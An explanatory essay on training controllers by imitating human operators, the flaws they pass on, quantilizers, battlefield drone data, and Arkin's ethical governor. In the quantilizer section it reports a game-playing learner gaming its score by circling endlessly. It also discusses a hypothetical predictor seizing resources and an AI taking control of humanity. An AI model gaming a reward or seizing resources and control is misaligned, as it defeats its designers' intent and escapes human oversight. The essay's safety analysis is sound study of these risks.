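# Imitating human operators as a path to autonomy, and the risk of inheriting their flaws

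## How a controller is learned from the record of human operators

Imitation learning builds an automatic controller from records of people doing the job. A person drives the car, guides the robot arm or flies the drone while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. A program then fits a model that responds to similar readings in the same way. Engineers use the method because skilled people can do many things that nobody has managed to write down as instructions. But people also get tired, frightened and angry. They share blind spots, and some break rules on purpose. A machine that copies them well may also copy the resulting behavior, and researchers disagree about how much of it the machine learns and what to do about it.

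*UAV-Flow++* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a drone flight becomes training data. Certified pilots, each with more than 800 hours in the air, flew commercial drones over three university campuses, following short instructions such as to orbit a car or hover beside a landmark. They flew using only the view from the drone's own camera, so that the video would match what a trained controller would later see. The researchers matched the video to the flight log by timestamp and kept five samples a second. Each sample became a training example containing the camera image, the drone's position and orientation, and the action. The action is a target position and heading calculated from the flight log, rather than the pilot's raw stick movements. The researchers collected 30,692 such flights.

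A *policy* is the rule by which a controller, human or machine, chooses an action from what it observes. The pilot has one, though nobody can inspect it directly. A *demonstration* is a record of what a human operator observed and did during one run of a task. The *horizon*, written T, is the number of decisions in one run. At five decisions a second, a 20-second flight has a horizon of 100. Long horizons worry engineers because small copying mistakes can lead a learner into situations that no demonstration covers, where it makes more mistakes. This is called *compounding error*.

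*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to get from demonstrations to a policy. It treats the operator's recorded action as the right answer and trains a network to predict it from the observation. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the formula for a miniature car that a person first drives by remote control. If s and v are the person's steering and speed in one video frame, and ŝ and v̂ are the network's predictions, then

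loss = average over all frames of [ (s − ŝ)² + w · (v − v̂)² ]

The weight w is at most 0.25, because steering matters more than speed for staying on the route. Suppose that, on a scale from −1 to 1, the driver steered 0.30 at speed 0.60 and the network predicted 0.20 and 0.40. With w at 0.25, that frame adds 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.02. Training adjusts the network to make the average over all frames small. The formula measures error against what the driver did, even if the driver was half asleep and drifting towards the kerb.

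A *reward* is a numerical score of how well a run went. Engineers use it to train a policy by trial and error, which they call reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues first cloned the pilots, adding simulated demonstrations to the real ones, and then let the controller practise in a simulator with a reward for completing the task. Its success rate on 273 simulated test flights rose from 75.58% after cloning to 93.16% after this practice.

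### Three policies and two gaps

Training a controller to imitate a human operator involves three policies: the standard, which is how the system ought to behave; the operator's policy, which is how the operator actually behaves, including on bad days; and the learned policy, which is what the controller ends up with.

Much of the technical literature calls the human operator "the expert" and treats the operator's behavior as the standard for the controller. Wei, Ragbir and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards*, trained a drone to fly between rows of fruit trees from a human pilot's example. They define the optimal policy as the one with the smallest measured difference from the expert's. This definition does little harm when the pilot is careful, but it does more when the expert is a motorist who speeds, because a policy that copies the speeding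 counts as optimal.

Keeping the policies apart gives a simple identity. Score each one on the same scale, over the same situations. Then

total shortfall = operator gap + copying gap

(standard − learned) = (standard − operator) + (operator − learned)

The *operator gap* is how far the operator falls short of the standard, and the *copying gap* is how far the learned policy falls short of the operator. If the standard scores 100, the operator 90 and the learned policy 85, the operator gap is 10 points and the copying gap is 5, for a total shortfall of 15. A perfect copy would score 90. More recordings of the same operators might reduce the copying gap but would not reduce the operator gap. Hiring operators who score 96 would raise the learned policy's score to 91 if the copying gap stayed the same. The copying gap can also be negative. If the operator scores 90 and the learned policy scores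 93, perhaps because it smooths out the operator's slips, the copying gap is −3 and the total shortfall is 7.

The identity holds for any scores because the operator's score cancels, so it is not evidence for or against copying people. It can help with diagnosis, but how much it helps depends on what the score counts. If drivers are scored only on arriving on time, one who speeds to do so has no operator gap. Breaking a rule affects the score only if the standard includes that rule. An average score can also hide the difference between a driver who makes small errors on every trip and one who drives very well but once runs somebody over.

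In practice, it is hard to separate the demonstrators' own failures from the controller's failure to copy them well. After cloning, Yang and colleagues' controller was 24.42 points short of a perfect success rate, and dividing that shortfall between the two causes would require the demonstrators' success rate on the same test flights. The real-world record also showed better flying than the pilots actually did, because annotators had removed clips with unsafe or ambiguous behaviour before training.

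The copying gap alone can make a system fail, and a low loss does not even guarantee that this gap is small. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of fast drone flight, describes a cloned controller that fitted its demonstrations almost exactly but completed none of its 60 missions. It crashed in about half of them and ran out of time in the others. The network received the previous command as an input, and in the expert's flights each command was within about 0.02 metres per second of the one before, so repeating the last command was nearly always right. Swapping in a different camera image or goal changed the controller's output by 0.01 metres per second, while swapping the previous command changed it by 0.85. The controller was barely using the camera image or the goal, and no test on the recorded data would have revealed this.

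### Random error, shared bias and misconduct

Operators fall short in different ways, and the differences matter for what a copy inherits.

*Random error* varies from one occasion or person to the next, with no common direction. A pilot takes a corner slightly wide on one lap and slightly tight on the next. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) notes that the path differs a little between any two laps in its demonstrations with a simulated drone.

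*Shared bias* is a mistake that many operators make in the same direction in similar situations. If a whole fleet flies with wide-angle cameras, which make obstacles look farther away than they are, most of the pilots will brake late. Adding more of these pilots to the record only adds more examples of late braking.

*Misconduct* is a knowing breach of a law or rule. Examples range from a driver who sees the sign for 50 but does 70 because the road is empty to a drone crew that attacks people it knows to be civilians.

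Whether a flaw in the record is random error or a consistent pattern depends on whose flying was recorded. One person's zigzag is random error among a hundred pilots, but it runs through every example in a dataset built from that person alone. In the simulated-drone experiment, a person flew for a minute or two and then corrected the drone for another four to eight minutes. The drone picked up that person's style, whether cautious or zigzagging.

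A log of actions doesn't show why an operator broke a rule. If a car is recorded at 70 in a 50 zone, the driver may have missed the sign in a moment's inattention, a tree may hide the sign from nearly everyone, or the driver may have read it and not cared. Behaviour cloning trains on the same recorded speed in each case. Treating misconduct differently from a mistake requires information from outside the log.

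### Where operator records are in use

Driving suits the method because a car's steering and speed are easy to log alongside its camera footage. Records from one kind of machine can also train another. Wei and colleagues cite a 2018 project that trained a drone to navigate city streets on data from cars and bicycles. With robot arms, a person usually guides the arm remotely while the system logs the commands. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, lists demonstrations across many robots among the main sources of experience for today's systems, along with simulation and feedback from real runs. The orchard drone also learned from *interventions*. The pilot watched the learned policy fly, took control when a crash looked likely, and handed control back once the drone was safe. After the first round of training, only those takeovers went into the dataset.

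Gao and colleagues also say that a data source must supply observations, feedback and "action correspondence" before a robot can learn behaviour from it. Action correspondence is a way of mapping the recorded material onto commands the robot can carry out. These requirements are useful for assessing the newest and largest collections of drone records, which come from the war in Ukraine.

### The market in battlefield data

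On 12 March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, opened the country's battlefield data to allies who want to train drone software (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, 2026). The offer covers millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Fedorov said the data already train networks that Delta, Ukraine's battle-management system, uses to detect ground and air targets (Euromaidan Press, *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, 2026).

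Partners may train on the data but not take it away. An official told UNITED24 Media for *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers send their training code to a secure platform, where the training takes place. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, see this as a bargaining strategy, because a partner who leaves loses access to both the existing data and any new data.

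The number of users has grown quickly. Germany agreed a data partnership in April. In August Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to Avengers AI Labs, the Ukrainian defence ministry's training platform (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). A month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for it. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the collection contains more than 5 million annotated frames, which the Ukrainians anonymise and release after a delay. Denmark signed a letter of intent in November (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

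Private firms sell similar material. Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, announced in June 2026 that it was offering more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. DefenseScoop noted in *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) that the company's chief executive did not disclose where the footage came from.

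Russia's defence ministry announced its own service on 12 October. The service gives drone developers a store of processed video from combat flights, Sputnik reported in *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026). More than 40 organisations had already connected to it, and the ministry has drawn up a single scheme for labelling what the videos show, the military television channel Zvezda reported (Звезда, *МО РФ создало сервис для обучения нейросетей военного назначения*, 2026).

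Machines trained on these collections learn mostly to recognise things. Antoniuk says the Avengers data is meant for recognising and classifying battlefield objects. According to the Ukrainian ministry, systems trained on that data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. Enabled Intelligence's labels cover aerial objects, vehicle types and activity on the ground. The Russian scheme is also for recognition.

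None of these public descriptions mentions the pilots' control inputs. Judging by them, the collections contain observations but not the pilots' actions, and behaviour cloning needs both. Ukraine or Russia may well have control logs that they do not advertise, since logging is easy. Betaflight, flight-control software that hobby pilots use, can record stick inputs and motor commands up to 8,000 times a second, as the *Drone Pilot Commands Dataset* demonstrates. *Race Against the Machine* (Bosello, Aguiari and colleagues, 2023) presents an open dataset of piloted racing flights that includes the control inputs. A developer could also try to estimate a drone's movements from its video and treat those as the pilot's actions, but the announcements do not describe anyone doing so.

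Ukraine's ministry has stated ambitions for its AI systems beyond recognition, including autonomous drone guidance, navigation without satellite signals and forecasting enemy behaviour, UNITED24 Media reported. The forecasts concern the enemy's behaviour, not the operators', and a drone that can recognise and track a target can steer towards it with conventional control software, without copying a pilot. CSIS, a Washington research institute, found in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that AI handled particular functions such as target recognition, tracking and the last stretch of navigation, and typically did not find, select and engage targets on its own.

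Operators' judgement can still enter through the labels. Steckler and Winter-Levy count annotation by operators with combat experience as a strength of the Ukrainian data. If those annotators tend to mark a certain kind of civilian truck as military, a recognition model will learn to do the same, even if the record contains no stick movements. The Russian archive holds video of *successful* drone use, according to the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (Российская газета, *Минобороны запустило сервис для обучения нейросетей военного назначения*, 2026), so selection also skews its examples towards targets that crews chose to attack and managed to hit.

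A fuller record of operators' decisions may soon exist. In the Ukrainian system, the software detects a target and recommends an attack, and a human operator decides whether to attack. A log of those decisions, each stored with the video the operator was watching, would be a complete demonstration, and a developer could train a controller to imitate it.

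## The case for copying operators

The main argument for copying operators is that they can demonstrate a skill without having to put it into words. Most people can pick up a mug, but few could say how hard to grip it or when to start closing their fingers. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) observe in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that in many fields it is simple to demonstrate a behaviour such as grasping but hard to design a reward that produces it.

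Copying also makes training data safer to collect. A car that learns by trial and error makes mistakes on a road with other people on it. With demonstrations, a competent person is in control while the computer records. Foster and colleagues add that imitation removes the need for exploration, so training tends to need less data and to be more stable. For robots, Gao and colleagues note that real attempts take time, equipment, energy and human supervision, and a single failure can damage an object or leave the robot stuck. This argument applies only to data collection, because the trained system must still operate by itself for the first time at some point.

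Another argument for copying human operators is that it makes machines easier for other road users to predict. A pedestrian takes a car's early slowing as a sign that the driver has seen her, and a machine trained on human driving should slow in much the same way. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues more generally that favouring the actions a human would be likely to take directs a system towards "safer and more predictable strategies". It offers no measurement of this. Predictability is also less useful when the habit is a bad one, since a driver who expects other cars to jump the lights can still get hit by one.

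### From ALVINN to the robots of 2026

The practice goes back to ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Learning from a human driver was still only a plan when Pomerleau described the first version in *ALVINN* (1988). He trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads because collecting enough real ones looked too difficult. After half an hour of training, it followed a wooded path about as accurately as a system his colleagues had spent many months building by hand, though at half the speed.

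In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1990) describes a network that learned to drive in under five minutes from a person's example. An earlier network, trained on artificial images of gentle curves, had trouble on a sharp real one. With the new method, a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour while the network trained on the camera image and the driver's steering. The network could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. He explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that to do the same by hand, a programmer would have to decide which features matter for each kind of road, write software to detect them and then work out how to steer by them. One hand-coded German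 system of the time reached 60 miles per hour, but only on highways.

But a driver who stays in the middle of the road never shows how to get back there, so the human record lacked examples of recovery. Pomerleau shifted each image sideways by computer to make 14 extra views from off-centre positions, and calculated the steering that would correct each one. He also replaced some of the stored examples at random, so that the driver's momentary mistakes would not build up in the training set.

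The next step was DAVE, a small off-road robot trained on video and the recorded actions of a person driving it remotely (*Off-road obstacle avoidance through end-to-end learning*). It crashed about every 20 metres in complex terrain. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA then built a full-sized successor, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). To avoid writing a collection of "if, then, else" rules, they collected about 72 hours of human driving and used the steering angle as the only training signal. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. That is one takeover every five minutes if each lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulations.

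Bojarski and colleagues also found that training on human driving alone was not enough, because the car would slowly drift off the road. Like Pomerleau, they added shifted images with calculated steering corrections. So even these early successes of copying depended on steering that no driver had demonstrated and that engineers had to specify, though they specified little compared with a full set of driving rules.

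Today's robots still start by learning from demonstrations, but from many more of them. The leading design is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the training data have grown from tens of thousands of remotely operated runs to tens of thousands of hours of experience across many robots. Developers also use videos of people, simulation and the robot's own attempts, and some then improve the model by reinforcement learning.

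Engineers also use demonstrations to fit a general model to a particular robot. *LocoPilot* (2026) fine-tuned a released model with 5.5 billion parameters on 258 demonstrations from the researchers' own robot. The model learned to pick up a cube and place it on a target when both were in view and the cube did not have to be turned much. The miniature car described earlier learns to drive by plain behaviour cloning.

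### Staying close to what people do

Researchers who worry about powerful optimisers make another argument for imitation. A system that maximises a score looks for the highest one available, even by means its designer would not approve of. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, cites a boat-racing game in which the learner circled endlessly to hit the same boost and never finished the race. Human players mostly try to finish, so a system that imitated them would too.

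Cohen and Hutter extend this argument to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A machine that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator is likely to be a good one.

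Cohen and Hutter also answer several objections. One, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a very good predictor of human actions might contain a part that decides what to think about, and that this part might seize resources to predict better. They reply that such a part would only have seen its choices affect the computation it belongs to. The simplest model of its situation would include only those effects, so it would have no reason to act on the outside world. This argument relies on simplicity, and no experiment supports it.

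The argument for copying operators is weaker for the smaller harms that cars and drones can cause, because staying close to human behaviour protects only against things that humans rarely or never do. No human has wiped out humanity, but many have driven drunk, and some have shot prisoners.

### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) turns the idea into an algorithm with a proof. The imitator keeps many candidate models of the operator and weights each by how well it has predicted the operator's choices so far. At every decision, it finds the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates gives each possible action, and takes the action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the chance that the operator is asked to choose instead.

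Suppose a car meets fog, and the two leading candidate models predict different behavior from the driver. One gives a 90% chance that she brakes and a 10% chance that she carries on. The other gives 60% and 40%. The car takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it brakes with probability 60%, carries on with probability 10%, and asks for help with the remaining 30%. If the two models agreed, it would not ask.

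Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions become rarer over time and that, with high probability, events that would have been very unlikely with the operator in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge. Unlike earlier proofs, theirs does not assume that the learner can start again after a crash. In a toy test, the imitator stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, any of whom would quit if the recommendations stopped fitting their tastes. Starting with about half a million candidate models, it asked for help about 487 times on average over 32,768 steps, or for roughly 4% of the clients' requests. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

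The proof requires the true operator to be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often infeasible. The bound is also very loose. Suppose an imitator makes 1,000 decisions between two possible actions, initially gives the right model a 50% chance, and has a caution setting (α) of 0.1. Their formula then limits an event's probability to below 100% only if the operator would have caused it less than about once in 10^2,100 runs. The toy imitator did far better than this bound, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that safe imitation is possible in principle than as a safety figure for any vehicle.

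Asking for help also requires someone who can answer in time, and that person is the same operator whose faults the imitator might copy. If the operator always speeds on empty roads, the leading models will all come to predict speeding, and the imitator will speed without asking.

### Quantilizers

A perfect imitator is no better than its operators, unless copying averages out their mistakes. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* as a way to do better without straying far from human behaviour. A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by a score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, in proportion to how often people take it. It simply imitates people when q is 100%, and becomes an optimiser limited to things people do as q approaches zero.

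The safety guarantee takes two steps. Let D(a) be the probability that an operator takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Keeping only the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each surviving action by at most 1/q, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

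expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the operators

With q at 10%, expected harm is at most ten times the operators' expected harm, and with q at 1%, at most a hundred times. The bound holds even if nobody knows c, so it covers harms that the designer forgot to include in the score. MIRI adds that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

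Suppose that an "action" is a whole drive, and that one of 1,000 recorded drives, or 0.1%, ends in catastrophe. With q at 1%, the machine chooses at random among the ten drives with the best scores. If the catastrophic drive is not among them, the risk is zero. If it is, the risk is one in ten, which equals the bound (0.1% / 1% = 10%). A score that rewards early arrival will tend to put reckless drives near the top, so the worst case is plausible. The bound depends on how often the operators' own drives end in catastrophe, and if only 0.001% did, it would be 0.1%.

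Carey expresses this dependence mathematically. If the harm missing from the score averages at most k in the demonstrations, it averages at most k/q under a quantilizer. In a companion essay, *When to use quantilization* (2019), he defends the assumption that k is small, arguing that teachers may forget to mention some failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That is reasonable to expect of a careful teacher, but much less plausible for tired drivers or frightened drone crews, who may not recognise their most common mistakes as mistakes.

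The score can also leave out good things that operators do. If careful drivers slow down near schools and the score counts only minutes, choosing the fastest drives removes that caution. Carey shows that when the unscored good or harm an action might do has no limit, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

The guarantee weakens further if the machine applies the rule to each decision separately. For a harm that depends on the whole sequence, the factor can reach (1/q)^T over T decisions. Even with q at 50%, a 20-second flight with 100 decisions gives a factor of 2^100, which makes the guarantee useless. The factor stays at 1/q if the harms of separate decisions add up, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences using an independence assumption of this kind. A crash that takes several bad choices in a row violates that assumption.

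A defender can reply that q is adjustable, and *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests setting it according to one's tolerance for risk. In the 1,000-drive example, raising q from 1% to 50% lowers the bound from 10% to 0.2%. But the machine then chooses at random from the better half of the drives, so it gives up most of the improvement the score was meant to bring.

The inequality limits success in the same way that it limits harm. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a hypothetical AI that can solve a Sudoku, but not the way a person would, so it usually fails when it imitates a person. If the imitation succeeds once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q at 10% succeeds at most once in 100,000.

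Carey tested the trade-off on recordings of people playing three simple games, giving the learners a score that did not quite match the real goal. Quantilizers did better on the real goal than a pure optimiser in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in a game about a hopping robot, and only with q at 1%, a setting that allows a hundredfold increase in harm. Larger values of q barely improved on imitation in that game, and in the other two the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The test covered only three games, so it is not much evidence.

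Even with q at 100%, the operators' own failures remain. A fleet making 10,000 drives a day at the operators' catastrophe rate of 0.1% would have about ten catastrophes daily. Cutting the share of catastrophic drives in the record tenfold would lower the bound as much as raising q tenfold, with little loss of performance. But someone would first have to decide which drives count as catastrophic.

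## The case for written rules instead of operator behaviour

Lawmakers have written down much of what soldiers and drivers must not do. An engineer could build a machine from those rules instead of from records of human behaviour, so that it would not inherit the operators' habits. In 2010 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued for this approach to armed robots in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He expects robots to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot that sometimes broke the law would still save lives if the soldiers it replaced broke it more often.

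### Arkin's six reasons

Arkin's first reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether the man in a doorway is armed may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A commander can accept losing a robot, so the robot can hold its fire until the evidence is clear. The second reason is better sensors, such as radar that works through walls. The third is that engineers can leave out the fear, anger and frustration that push soldiers towards crimes.

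The fourth reason concerns "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe and overlook whatever contradicts it. Arkin thinks this contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Fifth, before firing, a computer can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Sixth, a robot working alongside soldiers could report their violations, which might lead them to behave better.

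These are forecasts. Arkin's evidence is about the failings of soldiers, not the performance of robots. It includes a US army survey in which troops in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians. Better sensors and faster analysis could also help a human who makes the final decision. The first reason is weaker for drones than for ground robots, because a drone pilot on another continent is already out of danger. Arkin himself cites reports of abuses involving Predator and Reaper drones, and he worries that distance makes killing easier.

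### The ethical governor

Arkin's final report to the US Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), lists four parts of a design. The first suppresses unlawful actions after the robot's controller has proposed them. The second builds the legal limits into the controller from the start. The third adjusts the robot's behaviour after a violation, and the fourth advises operators about who will be responsible for using the robot.

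The first of these parts is the *ethical governor*, named after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a bolt-on component between the controller and the weapons. People write the constraints in advance. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the mission's rules of engagement, while obligations to attack come only from the rules of engagement. Once a human has authorised the mission, the governor lets the robot fire only if

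target identified with enough certainty
AND no prohibition applies
AND at least one obligation applies
AND a proportionate way to attack exists

A single prohibition is enough to stop an attack, and if no constraint applies either way, the robot does not fire.

Arkin and colleagues tested a prototype in simulation. In one case, loosely based on a real event, a drone is patrolling with permission to attack groups of enemy soldiers inside marked zones. It finds such a group at a funeral. The decision then goes through these steps:

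1. The controller, which the researchers set to attack any enemy it identifies, issues a command to fire.
2. The governor intercepts the command and turns the sensor data and mission information into logical statements. Among them are that the drone has identified the target and that the target is close to a cultural landmark, because the cemetery counts as one.
3. It retrieves the active constraints and checks the prohibitions first. One forbids attacking an identified target near a cultural landmark, and both of its conditions are true.
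4. It blocks the command and reports the reason, so that the human commander can be told.

If no prohibition had applied, the governor would have checked for an obligation to attack. It would then have searched through weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination that destroyed the target with the least harm to civilians.

Another of the team's simulations shows how that last search works. An enemy convoy is close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor rejects release positions that would damage either building and selects one that might kill the people in the taxi. This is allowed under a table the researchers filled in beforehand, which sets how much civilian harm is permissible at each of five levels of military importance. They chose the values only for illustration.

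The part that reacts to violations is simpler than its name, the "ethical adaptor", suggests. It keeps a running number called guilt, which rises when an attack does more civilian harm than the robot predicted or when a human criticises the robot. As the number passes successive thresholds, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons first and eventually of all of them, until humans have reviewed what happened. The increase after an attack is

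guilt added = a × (severity of the harm − the robot's threshold)

The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for more important missions. With a at 0.75, the researchers' value for a mission of middling importance, harm that exceeds the threshold by 40 points adds 30. For a more important mission with a factor of 0.25, the same deaths would add only 10. The researchers chose the weights arbitrarily. An operator who formally accepts responsibility may also be able to override the restriction, so even this design may still depend on the operator's judgement.

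### If the robot learns from soldiers

Several of Arkin's six reasons hold only if the robot does not learn its behaviour from soldiers. This is an inference from how behaviour cloning works, not an experimental finding. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint, for example, might fire at a fast-approaching car without knowing who is in it. The record would contain the car, its speed and the shot. A network trained on many such records will tend to fire at similar cars, even though it feels no fear and has no life to protect.

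The first, third and fourth reasons therefore do not apply to a robot that faithfully copies soldiers. If the soldiers shot early to protect themselves, fired in anger or treated ambiguous signs as hostile, the robot learns to do the same. The second and fifth reasons are also weaker. The robot might carry radar that works through walls, but soldiers who never had such radar cannot have demonstrated how to use it. The sixth reason still holds if the robot records everything and sends it to investigators, but if it learns what to report from soldiers' own reports, it will omit the same things they do.

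Arkin lists motives for killing civilians, such as revenge, punishment and looting, and calls them "alien to current artificial intelligence efforts". That was fair for the hand-designed controllers he had in mind in 2010. A cloned controller would also lack these motives, but it could reproduce their effects. If soldiers in the record fired more readily after a bomb had hit their convoy, the controller could learn to fire more readily whenever a burning vehicle is in view.

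How much of the soldiers' flawed behaviour the network copies depends on the recorded data. If a soldier's anger is unrelated to anything the sensors pick up, its effects appear in the data as random error, which the network can't link to any input. A governor placed over the cloned controller would also still block any attack that a written prohibition covers, whatever the recorded soldiers did, provided that the prohibition is precise enough for a computer to apply and the sensor data is correct.

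### What resists coding

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, doubts that robots can meet the legal duty to distinguish combatants from civilians. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he argues that a programmer needs a definition of a civilian and that the law does not supply a usable one. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 addition to it defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. A robot would also need sensors good enough to tell the two apart and enough understanding of the situation to interpret the sensor data. Sharkey's example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database of friendly radars and dives on the source if there is no match. It cannot tell whether the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft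 battery or sits on the roof of a school.

Sharkey divides the duty of proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to do the least harm once someone has decided to attack. The US military already has software for this. If 200 children are in a school near the target, the software might find a bomb that would kill 50 of them instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether the attack justifies killing 50 children, or any. Sharkey regards that as a subjective human judgement for which a commander must be accountable.

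The taxi case supports him. The governor solved the easy problem, finding a release position that spared both buildings. It did not calculate whether the convoy was worth the lives of the people in the taxi, because the researchers had already entered an answer in their table. A government could fill in such a table with great care, and an advantage of a table is that lawyers can read it and argue about it before the war. But five levels of importance cannot capture everything a commander would weigh, such as whether an attack would turn the local population against the attacking force, a question Sharkey raises.

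Sharkey's other objection is that the governor has no sensors of its own and depends on other systems, which engineers had yet to develop, to identify targets. If a recognition system confidently mistook 2% of civilian groups for soldiers, then of every 1,000 civilian groups the drone saw, 20 would reach the governor identified as enemies. The governor would block attacks on those near a hospital or a cemetery, but the rule protecting civilians would not be triggered for the rest. Sharkey goes too far, though, in saying that the governor has no "inference engine". The prototype does test facts against logical rules, but it cannot check whether those facts are correct.

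Arkin and colleagues concede much of this. They assume accurate identification of targets, which they describe as beyond the state of the art "in most situations". Recognition has improved greatly since then, as Ukraine's target-detection systems show, but detecting a truck does not establish whether its driver is a civilian.

Sharkey also argues that if soldiers behave badly, the money should go into better ethical training, monitoring and accountability for them, not into robots. This would help however the robots are built, because better-behaved soldiers do less harm and their records make safer training data.

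### Arkin's replies

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) goes further than Sharkey, stating that fully autonomous robots "would be incapable of meeting international humanitarian law standards". In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin replies that saying so does not make it true, and that he sees no fundamental scientific barrier. He adds that Human Rights Watch had itself found a moral case for using precision-guided weapons in cities because they spare civilians. If robots spared more civilians than soldiers do, the same reasoning would favour robots.

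His main reply is that robots do not need a human's full moral abilities if commanders use them only in narrow, well-defined situations, which he calls "bounded morality". He has in mind wars between states, where combatants are easier to identify, rather than the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time. He expects success "not soon and not easily", and he supports a moratorium on deployment until the machines meet international standards. He agrees with Sharkey that a robot cannot bear responsibility and that a human always must.

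The two men disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both think that nobody should have deployed such a robot at the time they wrote. They differ on whether research will eventually produce a lawful one, and a simulation with made-up weapon data cannot settle that. They also differ on what standard the robot should meet. Arkin compares it with a soldier, but in an online survey he ran for the army project, 66% of participants said that a robot should meet higher ethical standards than a soldier. The typical respondent was a young American or Western European man who liked technology, so the survey is a poor guide to what the wider public would accept.

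### A driving rule in numbers

Driving has rules that are much easier to code than proportionality. A leading example is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It turns the instruction to keep a safe distance into a formula. The gap must be large enough that the car behind will not hit the car in front, even if the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum distance as

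d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min at least, while the front car brakes at b_max at most. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Let the reaction time be half a second, the acceleration 2 m/s², the rear car's braking 4 m/s² and the front car's braking 8 m/s².

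- During the reaction time, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
- It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.

The minimum gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. A driver who habitually follows one second behind leaves 20 metres, and a controller cloned from that driver will do the same. The car in front seldom brakes at full force, so such a driver may go years without a crash, and a record of uneventful trips would not reveal the fault.

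A short proof shows that this gap is enough. Once the rear car has slowed to the front car's speed, the front car is the slower of the two from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, and the formula ensures it is not negative at the end. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules, including the case of two cars driving towards each other in one lane. In that case both cars must react and stop, and with the same numbers each needs about 65 metres, so the minimum gap is about 131 metres.

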